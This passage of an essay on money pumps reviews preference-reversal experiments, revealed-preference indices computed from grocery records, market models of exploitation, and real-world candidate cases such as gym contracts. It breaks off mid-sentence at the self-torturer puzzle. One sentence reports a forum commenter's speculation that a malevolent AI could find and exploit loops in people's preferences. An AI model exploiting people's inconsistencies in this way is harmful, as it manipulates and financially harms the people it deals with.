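Multiplying the number of reversals by the average gap suggests that people lost about $7.90 each in the first run and $2.80 in the second. These are large losses on gambles with expected values of $1 to $4. The amount open to exploitation fell by 64% in the pumped group, compared with 37% in the group that only practised. Much of this difference arose because the pumped group reversed more often at the start; both groups ended with about the same number of reversals. Even after losing money, people reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

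Without an exploiter, the same inconsistencies cost much less. In the usual experiment, a participant states a minimum selling price for a gamble, then gets a random offer and accepts it if it is at least that high. Overstating the price hurts them only when the offer falls between the gamble's true value to them and their stated price. Harrison calculated in 1994 that inconsistent decisions in one such experiment cost an average of 0.64 cents each, or about 12 cents if the decision was the one that counted. Braga objects that these figures are probably minimums. If the true value of the $ bet is as far below the price of the P bet as the price of the $ bet is above it, the expected loss is four times as high, though still far less than participants lost to the pump.

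Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the money pump more obvious to participants. Their 83 participants faced three pairs of gambles, one at a time, and knew they would have to make any trade that matched their stated preferences and prices. Whenever someone's preferences and prices conflicted, the experimenter took money from them through these trades and asked about the same pair again until their answers were consistent.

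According to Braga, 29 people reversed on the first pair, and they lost money for an average of 1.7 rounds before they stopped. At $2 a round, that would be $3.40 each. Across all the participants, 16 reversed on the second pair and 7 on the third. Of the 40 people who had lost money on either of the first two pairs, only one reversed on the third, compared with 6 of the 43 who had not. The numbers are small, but the 40 had already shown a tendency to reverse, so if losing money had no effect, we would expect them to reverse more often than the others.

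However, these participants never played any of the gambles. Their prices could only expose them to the pump, and they could have escaped it by pricing every gamble at a dollar. They learned how to avoid losing money in the experiment, but they had no reason to think about how much the gambles were worth to them.

### What did people learn?

If people become consistent after losing a few dollars, an exploiter gets only a round or two out of each victim. This protects them more generally only if they carry the lesson over to new situations. In *Rationality spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003) found that after a pump had taught people not to reverse, they also reversed less in other tasks where no money was at stake, including gambles whose prizes were environmental experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. In a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren got the same effects by explaining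 money pumps with hypothetical examples, without taking any money.

But people may just have learned to give different prices. Cherry and colleagues report that participants stopped reversing by lowering their stated values, mostly for the $ bet. In her interview, Lichtenstein pointed out that the student would have to price the $ bet at 399 points or less if he changed nothing else. He replied that this would be "Just to make myself look rational", and that he wouldn't actually part with the gamble for 399. He also still preferred to play the P bet. With real money at stake, he might well have said 399 while still preferring the P bet and valuing the $ bet at more than 399.

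A lower price for the $ bet is ambiguous, because someone who had overpriced it and realised their mistake would also lower their price. Since most reversals seem to involve overpriced $ bets, many of the participants may really have improved. Experimenters could check by asking them, after the pump, to choose between the $ bet and various sums of money. Someone who has cut their price from $5 to $3 but still takes the $ bet over $4 has only hidden the inconsistency, and an exploiter who asks for choices instead of prices could still find it.

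Cherry and Shogren's experiment gives some support to the less flattering interpretation. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report that people who had learned about money pumps in that experiment also put lower values on long shots later, outside any reversal task. This suggests a rule of thumb, something like "don't say that a long shot is worth a lot". The rule protects people against this particular pump, whatever their preferences are, but it could also lead them to sell a long shot for less than they think it is worth.

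Preference reversals may become less common even without a money pump. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had groups of five people sell each gamble in five successive auctions, and nobody exploited their inconsistencies. In one type of auction, where the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest bid, the usual reversals fell from 27 of 60 choices to 10, while opposite reversals rose from 2 to 8. But people tended to move their bids towards the last market price, which in this type of auction is near the bottom of the range. This would lower inflated prices for $ bets even if nobody had thought more carefully about them.

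Loomes and colleagues removed this bias by using the median bid as the market price. Their 175 participants traded a 19% chance of £18 and an 81% chance of £4 over six rounds. Based on selling prices, there were 49 usual and 10 opposite reversals in the first round, and 42 usual and 19 opposite in the last. Six rounds of seeing market prices did not make people more consistent, as total reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 based on selling prices and from 49 to 53 based on buying prices.

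Seeing the gambles played may work better. Kim and Hoffman (2015), in *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, found that reversals disappeared when people watched the gambles played before making any decisions. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that playing the gambles out, even without paying anyone, made the answers compatible with stable preferences plus random error. This makes sense if most reversals are pricing mistakes, because people who see a $ bet lose repeatedly learn that they have overpriced it.

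That kind of experience would do little to help the dean's recruit, who knows exactly what each contract offers and still has cyclic preferences. He might learn from losing $60 to stop trading with the dean, but he wouldn't learn which of his three preferences to change. We also can't tell from the experiments on reversals whether he would change any of them.

### An unusually easy pump

The experimenters had nearly every advantage an exploiter could want. They knew the participants' choices and prices because they had just asked for them. They chose which offer came first, could create gambles and take them back at will, and could hold people to their answers. Such experiments can show how much people lose to a pump once it is running, but not how often they would encounter one.

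The losses would probably have been smaller if people had not been obliged to trade. The student saw what was happening by the second trade, and someone in his position could normally walk away with the P bet. On the other hand, Berg and colleagues allowed only one round of trades per reversed pair in each run, and Chu and Chu stopped as soon as people became consistent. An exploiter could go on for longer with someone slower to notice.

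People may also learn more slowly outside the laboratory. Loomes and colleagues point out that participants lost their money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss, and that the connection was clear. Someone who bought the $ bet in January, swapped it in March and sold the P bet to a different trader in June might never connect the three trades.

The experimenters also had no costs to cover. In the second run of Berg and colleagues' experiment, the average reversal was worth $1.77 to them and took three trades to collect. If each trade had cost an exploiter 60 cents in time and fees, he would have lost 3 cents a round.

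## How much money could be extracted from ordinary shoppers?

Supermarket customers don't state their preferences as people in experiments can, but they leave a record of what they bought at which prices. Economists have searched such records for inconsistencies. For several hundred American households, they estimated that someone could in theory have extracted about 6% of the money spent on the inconsistent purchases. It is much less clear that these households had strictly cyclic preferences or lost anything to anyone.

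### What purchases reveal

Suppose a man buys coffee and biscuits once a month. In January, biscuits cost $1 a packet and coffee $2 a jar, and he buys one packet and two jars for $5. In February, biscuits cost $2 and coffee $1, and he buys two packets and one jar, again for $5. Each month he could have bought the other month's basket for $4, so he seems to prefer January's basket in January and February's in February.

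If someone buys basket x at prices p when basket y would have cost no more, economists call x *revealed preferred* to y. In symbols, p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the total cost of x at those prices. If y would have cost less, x is *strictly* revealed preferred. Smeulders (2015), in *Testing Theories of Choice Behaviour*, explains that a shopper who picks one of two equally expensive baskets may be indifferent between them, but one who picks the more expensive basket has given up money to get it.

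A shopper violates the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) if their revealed preferences form a loop that includes at least one strict preference. Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfying GARP could always have come from someone with transitive preferences who was maximising a single utility function.

A violation doesn't prove that the shopper has a strict cycle. In the example, each basket is strictly revealed preferred to the other, but nobody can strictly prefer each of two baskets to the other at the same time. Either the man's preferences changed between January and February, or at least one purchase did not reflect how he ranks the two baskets. Someone with cyclic preferences might well shop like this, because they may prefer something else on a full shelf to whatever they take, but so might someone who misread a price tag.

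### How the index works

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) imagine an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences, and suppose she knows what the shopper will buy. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) illustrate the arbitrageur's strategy in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, using the numbers I gave for the coffee and biscuits.

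In January she sells the man his basket for $5 and buys February's basket in the shop for $4. In February she sells him that basket for $5 and buys January's for $4. She has made $2, and if she started with a January basket in stock, she has one again. The money pump index is this profit as a share of what he spent, here $2 out of $10, or 20%.

For a loop of *m* purchases, in which the shopper buys basket x₁ at prices p₁, basket x₂ at prices p₂ and so on, the formula is

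MPI = [p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + pₘ·(xₘ − x₁)] ÷ [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + pₘ·xₘ]

Each term in the first bracket is what the shopper could have saved on that trip by buying the next basket in the loop.

Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, works through a case with three goods and three shopping trips. The prices are (2, 1, 4) on the first trip, (2, 3, 1) on the second and (2, 4, 3) on the third. The shopper buys the quantities (1, 1, 2), then (1, 2, 1), then (1, 1, 3). At each trip's prices, the three baskets cost:

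| | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | **$11** | $8 | $15 |
| Trip 2 | $7 | **$9** | $8 |
| Trip 3 | $12 | $13 | **$15** |

The shopper paid the amounts in bold. Three loops violate GARP:

- Trips 1 and 2: basket 2 would have saved $3 on trip 1, and basket 1 would have saved $2 on trip 2. The index is 5/20, or 0.250.
- Trips 2 and 3: the savings are $1 and $2, and the index is 3/24, or 0.125.
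- Trips 1, 2 and 3: the savings are $3, $1 and $3, and the index is 7/35, or 0.200.

Trips 1 and 3 don't form a loop by themselves, because basket 3 would have cost $15 on the first trip, when the shopper spent only $11. Echenique and colleagues summarise a household by the mean or median of its loops. For this shopper, the mean is 0.192 and the median is 0.200.

### Two years of groceries

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to checkout records from four grocery stores in a Midwestern city between June 1991 and June 1993. The records cover purchases of food such as bacon, cereal, coffee and ice cream by 494 households. The researchers grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods. (The data therefore cover 104 weeks, not 26 as Kader says.) They then looked for loops of two, three or four periods.

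Of the 494 households, 396 (80%) violated GARP at least once. Among these households the index averaged about 6%. Kader reanalysed the data and found that half of them averaged between 3.5% and 8.0%. The most inconsistent household averaged 27.8%, and the worst single loop reached 40.1%.

Echenique and colleagues convert the 6% into about $12.80 a month, based on average monthly food spending of $213. This is probably too high for the purchases they studied. The data contain only about seven usable purchases per household in each four-week period, and seven purchases of products such as cereal and coffee can hardly have cost $213 in 1991. The $12.80 seems to be right only if households were just as inconsistent when buying the rest of their food.

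The 6% also applies only to the periods that form a loop. The typical household that violated GARP had two contradictory pairs of periods out of a possible 325. Two pairs involve at most four of the 26 periods, so the loss is less than 1% of the household's spending over two years, or about $51 even at $213 a period.

Poorer households had a higher index, and large households had a lower one. We might have expected large households to have a higher one, since pooling several people's choices can create cycles, as in Condorcet's paradox. Echenique and colleagues also describe older and less educated households as more inconsistent, but these differences were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

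### More loops than anyone can check

Twenty-six periods can form about 4.4 × 10²⁵ loops, so Echenique and colleagues only examined loops of up to four periods. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment with the same title, showed that computing the exact mean or median index is NP-hard, which means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable as the number of periods grows.

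Smeulders and colleagues proposed using each household's lowest and highest index instead, because a computer can find these quickly without listing every loop. In the supermarket data, the lowest averages 3.4% and the highest 9.4%. The two are equal for 75 households but far apart for many others.

Kader estimates the mean by sampling. He shuffles the 26 periods into a random order and takes 625 loops from it. All 325 pairs of periods are included, and the other 300 loops each link the last period in a run of three or more neighbouring periods back to the first. He then discards the loops that satisfy GARP and computes the index for the rest.

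Without a correction, short loops would be overrepresented, because every shuffle yields every pair but a particular three-period loop appears in only 3 out of 650 shuffles on average. Each three-period loop that appears therefore gets about 217 times the weight of a pair. With enough shuffles, the weighted average approaches the exact mean over all loops.

The program stopped after 1,200 shuffles for most households. The estimates average 6.07%, compared with 6.10% for loops of up to four periods alone. Kader concludes that leaving out longer loops made almost no difference. This may be right, but a particular five-period loop appears in only about one shuffle in 72,000, so 1,200 shuffles would usually miss it. The estimates also match the exact mean for the 75 households whose lowest and highest index coincide, but any average of such a household's loops would match, because they all have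 the same index. The exact means must average between 3.4% and 9.4% whatever the long loops contribute, so the extractable share remains modest.

### Coupons, full cupboards and changing tastes

Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but 14% of purchases took place at other prices, mainly because of coupons. If the man in the example had a coupon for $1.10 off each jar of coffee in January, his basket cost $2.80 and the other would have cost $2.90. In that case he didn't pass up a cheaper basket that month, and the violation disappears. Echenique and colleagues did not conclude that four in five households are irrational.

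To test whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the results, Echenique and colleagues assumed that each recorded price is the true price plus a random error. They then calculated how large a money pump these errors could create for a household that chose consistently at the true prices. They based the size of the errors on the coupon discounts, whose standard deviation was 1.1 cents per unit. No loop had a money pump too large for errors of this size to explain at the 5% significance level, so they could not reject the hypothesis that these consumers were rational.

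By itself, this is weak evidence that they were. The test treats every household as if its true choices were on the edge of inconsistency, so that any error could make them look inconsistent. Most consistent households would not be that close to the edge, so the test attributes too much to error and will miss some real inconsistencies, as Echenique and colleagues acknowledge. Even when they repeated the test with errors a fifth as large, they could reject consistency for only about 5% of the loops. Price errors could therefore explain most of the violations, but we can't tell how many they do explain.

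The man in the example may also have bought two jars of coffee in January and still had one left in February. He would then need less coffee that month, even though it had become cheaper. Combining purchases into four-week periods reduces this problem, but a household can easily store coffee or sugar for longer than that.

A shopper may also look inconsistent because what he wanted changed, for example if he had guests in January who drank coffee and guests in February who ate biscuits. Echenique and colleagues looked for changing tastes by comparing purchases of ice cream with purchases of all other food. If people want ice cream more in summer, comparisons of summer with other seasons should give larger pumps. They found no sign of this, with an average index of 1.5% between summer and winter and 2.2% between winter and spring. But as they point out, shops tend to lower the price of a product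 when demand for it peaks. Someone who buys more ice cream in summer, when it is also cheaper, looks consistent even if their tastes have changed.

The number of households that violated GARP is also hard to interpret. Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who had the same budgets and prices as the real households but divided their money at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP. This is probably because when someone spends a little on every product, price rises and falls mostly cancel out, so the bigger basket costs more in both periods. Real households were surely not less rational than the random shoppers, but they buy a few favourite brands, which makes contradictions in their choices easier to detect.

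### Would the shopper lose anything?

Nobody took this money from the households, and Echenique and colleagues call their arbitrageur a fictional character. An economist can calculate her profit from old receipts, but only after the chance to trade at those prices has passed. To earn it, she would have to know in advance what each household was going to buy, persuade the household to buy from her instead of the shop, and store bacon, eggs and ice cream for weeks or months.

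Lanier and colleagues show that the arbitrageur doesn't need perfect foresight. Suppose prices and purchases follow a stable pattern, and she knows how often each set of prices occurs and how often the shopper buys each basket, but not when. In the long run, she can still earn as much per period as an arbitrageur who foresees everything, but she would need to be very patient and able to store a lot of food.

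Even if she succeeded, the shopper would be no worse off, because he pays $5 for his basket in both January and February whether he buys from her or from the shop. Her $2 is what he could have saved by buying the two baskets in the opposite order, if he didn't mind which he had in which month. By contrast, the dean's recruit loses $60 and ends up with the contract he already had.

Kader describes a version in which the shopper does lose money. In January he bought that month's basket even though February's was $1 cheaper, which showed that he would pay at least $1 to swap February's basket for January's. In February he showed that he would pay at least $1 for the reverse swap. An arbitrageur who sold him both swaps would leave him with his original basket and $2 less. But this works only if he is willing to make both swaps while she is trading with him, and two purchases a month apart don't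 show that he ever was.

### Counting everything an arbitrageur could take

Loops can share purchases, and an arbitrageur can't exploit the same purchase twice, so an average over loops doesn't measure how much she could extract altogether. Lanier and colleagues therefore let her reassign all the baskets at once, choosing which trip to buy each one on so that her total profit is as high as possible. They call this profit the *total money pump*. In Kader's example, her best option is the loop through all three trips, which earns her $7 of the $35 the shopper spent.

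The total money pump is zero only if purchases satisfy a stricter condition than GARP, called *cyclical monotonicity*. It requires that no rearrangement of the baskets among the trips would have lowered the total cost. Someone with consistent preferences can violate it. Suppose a woman buys one jar of coffee at $1, then gets a pay rise and buys two jars at $2 each. She satisfies GARP, because she couldn't have bought two jars with the dollar she spent the first time. But an arbitrageur could buy two jars at $1 and one at $2, for $4 in total, and sell all three to her for the $5 she spent.

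The woman hasn't contradicted herself by buying more coffee when she has more money. Lanier and colleagues prove that the total money pump equals the least she could have overpaid if she were trying to maximize the satisfaction from her spending, added up across all her trips. This might matter to someone who could plan their spending years ahead. But the total money pump is an even worse measure of exposure to strict cycles than the money pump index, because it also counts the effects of a change in income.

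### Other ways to measure inconsistency

Economists had measures of inconsistency long before the money pump index. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, compare several of them and add their own, the *swaps index*. Applied to the three baskets in Kader's example, they give:

| Measure | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index | smallest cut, by the same percentage in every budget, that removes all violations | 22% |
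| Varian's index | the same, but each budget can have a different cut | 22% on trip 2, none on the others |
| Houtman and Maks's index | smallest number of purchases to leave out so that the rest are consistent | 1 of 3 |
| Swaps index | number of better baskets that the shopper passed over, according to the ranking that fits best | 2 |
| Money pump index | average share of spending that an arbitrageur could extract | 19% |

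Afriat's index depends only on the weakest link of a loop, because breaking any one link breaks the loop, while the money pump index adds up all the links. In the supermarket data, Afriat's index averages about 2.3% and the money pump index averages 6.1%.

Afriat's index and the money pump index can differ much more than that. Echenique and colleagues construct a loop of three purchases in which the shopper might spend 10 cents, 10 cents and $1. For the first two purchases, the next basket in the loop would have cost exactly the same, but for the third it would have cost only 1 cent. Any cut in the budgets, however small, breaks this loop, so Afriat's index is zero. The money pump index is 99 cents out of $1.20, or 82.5%. An exploiter might still get nothing, because the shopper may be indifferent between the baskets in the first two links and have no reason to swap them.

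Apesteguia and Ballester object that measures based on money can mismeasure how much a mistake matters to the person who makes it. Someone who picks the worst option has done worse than someone who picks the second best, but a measure based on money can rank the second person's mistake as worse if the prices are close in the first case and far apart in the second. The swaps index avoids this problem by ignoring prices, so it doesn't measure how much an exploiter could charge.

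### Are consistent people richer?

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) found that inconsistent people have less money, as we would expect if inconsistency is expensive. The participants in its online experiment were 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

Each participant made 25 choices. In each one, they divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pick one account at random, with equal chances, and pay them only for the points in it. The exchange rate between the accounts varied between choices. Putting a point in one account might mean giving up two in the other, just as a shopper gives up coffee to buy biscuits. At the end, the computer picked one of the 25 choices and paid 25 euro cents per point.

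Choi and colleagues scored each participant with a version of Afriat's index in which 1 means perfect consistency with GARP. Younger people and those with higher incomes and more education had higher scores. Among households with similar income, education, occupation and family structure, an increase of one standard deviation in the score of the person mainly responsible for the finances was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. Adding controls meant to capture further differences in circumstances, preferences and beliefs changed this little.

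This is a large difference, but it doesn't show that cyclic preferences made anyone poorer. Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a sign of general decision-making ability, which also affects the many choices that determine a household's wealth. They note that people may violate GARP because they miscalculate, make a mistake in carrying out a choice, or use a simple rule for a complicated problem. Someone who rushes through an online experiment may also neglect their pension and lose money that way, even if they have no strict preference cycles. Causation could also partly run the other way, if money worries make it harder to concentrate on the experiment.

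The experiment is also a poor test for longer cycles, because with only two accounts, choices violate GARP only if two of them directly contradict each other. It can't detect people like the dean's recruit, whose choices between pairs of contracts form a loop even though no two of them conflict.

What an arbitrageur could extract also seems far too small to explain the difference in wealth. For a household with $100,000, 15% is $15,000. An arbitrageur who took $12.80 every four weeks, much more than the supermarket data suggest, would need about 90 years to collect that much. Inconsistency about houses, loans or investments could cost far more than inconsistency about groceries, but neither the checkout records nor the experiment measured it.

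## Outside the laboratory, who or what would run the pump?

In the experiments, the researchers ran the pump themselves, and in the supermarket study the arbitrageur was imaginary. For cyclic preferences to cost people money in ordinary life, someone else would need a reason to run a pump, or people would have to lose money without an exploiter. Competition makes it hard to earn a living as an exploiter, and most of the proposed real cases turn out not to be money pumps. Losing money without an exploiter seems easier, because it takes only a long series of small choices that each look like an improvement.

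### How competition protects people

In *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines a buyer who would pay $10 million for an apple because he believes that eating one will save his life. His mistake costs him nothing, because everyone pays the same market price for apples. But if he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him a fortune.

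Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, similarly prove that money pumps don't occur in a competitive market in equilibrium, where prices balance supply and demand. No consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behaviour, even if they are wrong, but it requires their preferences to be *time-separable*, which roughly means that how much they enjoy today's consumption doesn't depend on what they consume on other days.

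Laibson illustrates this with a consumer who lives for three days. Think of her consumption as food. She has 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3, or (3, 2, 1) for short. If she consumes c₁, c₂ and c₃ on the three days, she ranks her options by

- day 1: ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃)
- day 2: ln c₂ + ½ ln c₃.

The logarithms mean that each extra unit of food on the same day adds less than the one before. On day 1 she cares equally about days 2 and 3, but on day 2 she cares twice as much about that day as about day 3. She doesn't foresee this change.

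A monopolist, the only trader she can deal with, offers her 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 units of food for days 1, 2 and 3 in exchange for her 3, 2 and 1. She accepts, because the more even split between days 2 and 3 makes up for the food she gives away. On day 2 she has 1.46 units for each remaining day, but now she wants more for day 2. He offers her 1.84 and 0.92, and she accepts again. She ends up with less food on every day than she started with, and he keeps about a third of a unit, or 5.6% of the total.

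| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After the first trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
| After the second trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

Competing traders have to offer her better prices until none of them keeps any of the food. She still makes two pointless trades, but she ends up with everything she had at the start.

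It isn't clear that the theorem covers the dean's recruit. The consumer has an orderly ranking each day, which changes overnight, while the recruit's preferences are cyclic all along. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* cites Gabrieli and Ghosal (2013), who showed that an equilibrium may not exist when preferences over time are intransitive. The theorem describes what happens in equilibrium, so it tells us little about a market without one.

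Competition would probably help the recruit anyway. If several deans could grant him the same contracts, and each swap cost them $5 in paperwork, they would undercut each other until the fee fell from $20 to about $5. He would then lose $15 a round instead of $60. Nobody would profit from him, but he would still be paying for paperwork that returned him to the contract he started with. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, found that when trading is costly, money pumps are plausible only if people have inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. The recruit seems to be at risk because he doesn't think about which offer he will accept next.

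The theorem also limits what we can infer from the rarity of money pumps. If competition stops the pumps, we would seldom see them, however common the preferences that make people vulnerable to them. Yet according to Laibson, economists sometimes argue that these preferences must be uncommon because we seldom see people impoverish themselves this way.

### Trading something worthless

Rubinstein and Spiegler's *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008) is less reassuring. It studies people who observe one previous buyer of a lottery and buy it themselves if that buyer's experience was good.

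Suppose a lottery pays $1 nine times out of ten and costs its owner $20 the tenth time. On average a buyer loses $1.10. But nine out of ten previous buyers are pleased with it, so someone who decides by asking one of them at random will buy it 90% of the time. A seller who designs lotteries with frequent small gains and rare large losses can make money from people who choose this way.

Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this kind of exploitation can happen in a market, as speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. In their 2006 working paper, they add that the market limits how much people can lose.

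So a market protects people in one model and can be used to exploit them in the other. The two results are compatible because the people in them make different mistakes. Laibson and Yariv's consumers may mispredict their own future choices. Rubinstein and Spiegler's buyers misjudge what they are buying, and competition between sellers lowers the price of a bad lottery without correcting that mistake.

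Neither model requires anyone to have a strict preference cycle. Laibson's consumer changes her mind, and the lottery buyer relies on a sample of one. Still, judging by these models, someone exploiting cyclic preferences would do best where he had no rivals, or where his victims found it hard to tell what they were getting.

### Finding victims and keeping them

An exploiter would first have to find people with strict cycles. Perhaps three in a hundred have one he could use. If each of them paid $3.40 before stopping, which is about what the first victims lost in Chu and Chu's experiment, he could expect to make 10 cents for each person he approached. Those 10 cents would have to cover the cost of learning their preferences, obtaining the goods and making several swaps.

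Someone who knew his customers well enough to pump them could probably do better by selling them something at a high price. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Real-world examples of money-pumping* thinks a malevolent AI could find the loops in people's preferences faster than they could correct them, but adds that an AI with so much computing power might have more effective ways to gain an advantage over them.

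The victims would also have to be willing to swap. *Against Dutch Book Arguments*, a blog post, points out that choosing between two things you don't have is different from giving up one for the other. People tend to favour what they already have, and the post argues that this is often reasonable, because they know how it works. In the experiments on cyclic choices, people chose between gambles they didn't own. Someone whose choices were cyclic there might refuse at least one of the swaps if they owned the gamble they would be giving up.

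People can also adopt a rule, such as to stop trading in a good when they notice they are being pumped. The rule limits the loss to a round or so without changing their preferences. Several commenters in the thread expect people to do this or to become indignant. One mentions penny auctions, in which people pay for each bid, and says customers gradually realise what is happening and leave.

Reputation also discourages money pumping, since a shop that sold people the same coat twice would soon lose business as word spread. Most traders want customers to come back, and the blog post argues that deliberate money pumping is therefore relatively rare, though it advises investors to remove any loops they notice in how they trade. These obstacles are weakest for someone who deals with many strangers once each, but such a trader has little time to learn what any of them prefers.

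### Has anyone found a real one?

The person who started the forum thread had been looking for a real money pump for a few months without success. Others proposed many examples. One joked that toll roads qualify, because drivers pay to go somewhere and pay again to come back. But those drivers get a trip for their money, while the victim of a money pump gets nothing.

| Proposed case | Same holding, less money? | What they got, or why they paid |
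|---|---|---|
| Gambling in a casino | No, they end up with less money but never trade back | Excitement, although some gamblers want to stop and can't |
| Keeping up with fashion | Only if they buy back a style they had got rid of | Being in style each year |
| Keeping savings at low interest while owing money on a credit card | No, there is no series of swaps | Cash they can reach |
| Cancelling life insurance and buying it again when older | Roughly, but at a higher price | Some years without premiums |
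| Buying a game console, selling it at a loss to pay the rent, then buying another | Yes | Some use of the console |
| Selling a book and buying it back for more | Yes | The shop didn't know what the book was worth |
| Trading weapons in an online game | Yes | The player misjudged some of the deals |

The book case comes from a former dealer in used and rare books. Before shops had computerised inventories, he sometimes bought a book that had gone up in value since the staff priced it, then sold it back to the same shop. Once, as far as he remembers, the shop paid him fifteen times what he had paid the day before. If he bought the book for $5, the shop ended up with the same book and $70 less. The shop paid more because its staff had now looked at the book properly and knew more about it than when they sold it, not because its preferences were cyclic.

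The weapon trader came closest to the definition. While playing EverQuest, he tried to exchange a mediocre weapon for a better one through a series of deals, often adding some money. He eventually traded back for his original weapon and had considerably less money. Nobody planned this, since he chose the deals himself. He also says that he sometimes realised after a deal that he was worse off, which sounds more like overvaluing a weapon and correcting the mistake than like preferring each weapon to the last. To be certain, we would need to know whether he would have made the same trades again with the same information.

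Payday loans are harder to classify. One commenter describes people who borrow against their salary every month for years. Suppose someone borrows $400 two weeks before each payday, for a fee of $60. They pay $720 a year in fees, which they could avoid by cutting their spending by $400 once. Each loan gets them $400 two weeks early, but after a year they are just as short of money before payday as they were at the start. They could keep borrowing this way without a strict cycle in their preferences. They may intend each month's loan to be the last, which would make them similar to Laibson's consumer, who expects tomorrow's priorities to match today's. Or they may have no spare $400.

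Investors can also buy and sell the same thing at a loss. *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026), a note by the investment firm Elm Wealth, considers whether a trader could pump people who expect past returns to continue. Someone who buys a share at $110 because it has been rising, then sells it at $100 because it has been falling, ends up with no share and $10 less. Here, too, the preference for holding the share depends on a belief that changed between the trades.

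A sceptic could object that this test is too easy to pass because, as a commenter points out, we can always say that the victim enjoyed being pumped, and then nothing counts as a money pump. Another reply in the thread suggests that people who want some intangible benefit should look for a cheaper way to get it. A gambler who wants excitement, for example, should be glad to find a casino with better odds. If the recruit enjoys changing contracts, he should be just as happy to swap two of them back and forth for $5 a time as to go round all three for $20 a time. If he refuses the cheaper swaps, we can't explain his payments by saying that he likes swapping.

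None of the cases clearly involves a strict cycle. This is only weak evidence that such cases don't exist, because forum members were working from memory and hearsay, and a successful money pump would feel like a series of good deals to its victim. But if large money pumps were common, somebody would probably have noticed.

### Gyms make money without a cycle

Firms profit from customers' mistakes. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied the records of 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Many members could choose between a monthly contract for $70 to $85, which renewed automatically until they cancelled, and a ten-visit pass for $100.

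Members who paid the full price of a monthly contract attended about 4.4 times a month in their first six months. This worked out at $17.27 a visit, when they could have paid $10 with passes. Four out of five would have saved money that way. Over their whole membership they spent $1,423 on average, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with passes. On average, more than two months passed between their last visit and the end of their contract.

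Members probably chose the monthly contract because they expected to go more often. In a small survey at a shopping mall, DellaVigna and Malmendier asked people who used a health club how many times they would go in the following month. The average answer was 9.5. At $80 a month, 9.5 visits cost $8.42 each, so the monthly contract would have been the better deal. DellaVigna and Malmendier think that people overestimate either their future self-control or how efficiently they will get things done, including cancelling the contract. Pressure from sales staff may also have contributed. But one group of 1,566 members who had information from their health insurer about an offer of $6 a visit still took monthly contracts that cost them $10.31 a visit.

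Someone who prefers the monthly contract because they expect to go to the gym nine times, and regrets it after going four times, has made a bad forecast, which isn't a strict cycle. They also got something for their money, although they overpaid. Members with annual contracts, which didn't renew automatically, lost nothing on average compared with buying passes.

The clubs offered everyone the same contracts and waited. Unlike someone running a money pump, they didn't have to find out anyone's preferences, offer anything in a particular order or take anything back.

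We might expect a rival to win these customers by telling them what they really pay. Laibson explains why this can fail, using a model of banks. With invented figures, suppose an account costs a bank $100 a year to run, and half of its customers run up $60 in fees that they didn't anticipate. Competition forces the bank to break even, so it charges $70 for the account:

- Careless customers pay $130.
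- Careful customers pay $70 and spend, say, $10 worth of effort on avoiding the fees.
- An honest rival without hidden fees would have to charge $100.

If the rival explains all this to the careless customers, they will stay where they are and start avoiding the fees, because $80 is less than $100. The rival will have paid to inform them and gained nothing. In this model, competition eliminates the banks' profits only by passing the careless customers' money on to the careful ones.

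A firm that wants to profit from irrational customers therefore has easier methods than a money pump. The gym members' average loss of $614 is about 180 times what the first victims lost in Chu and Chu's experiment.

### Losing without an exploiter

Competition also doesn't stop people from making themselves worse off. Laibson gives his consumer a different starting point, (2.5, 2, 1.5), and lets her foresee everything she will do. On day 1 she knows that on day 2 she will move food from day 3 to day 2, however much she leaves. She therefore eats more on day 1 and ends up with (3, 2, 1). She still gets 6 units in total, so nobody has taken anything from her. But on each day she would prefer the original plan to the result.

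Her ranking changes from day to day. Quinn's (1990) *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* describes someone who can do worse without any such change. The self-torturer wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference between them. The dial starts at 0. Each week he can try out and compare different settings for free, and afterwards the dial returns to its previous position. He must then either leave it there or turn it up by one for $10,000, knowing that he can never turn it back down.

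In the first week he compares settings 0 and 1, feels no difference, and takes the $10,000. He has the same reason to do so in the second week, and in every week after that. If he continues to the end, he will have $10 million after about 19 years. He will also be in so much pain that he would gladly give up all the money to return to 0. His preferences form a strict cycle:

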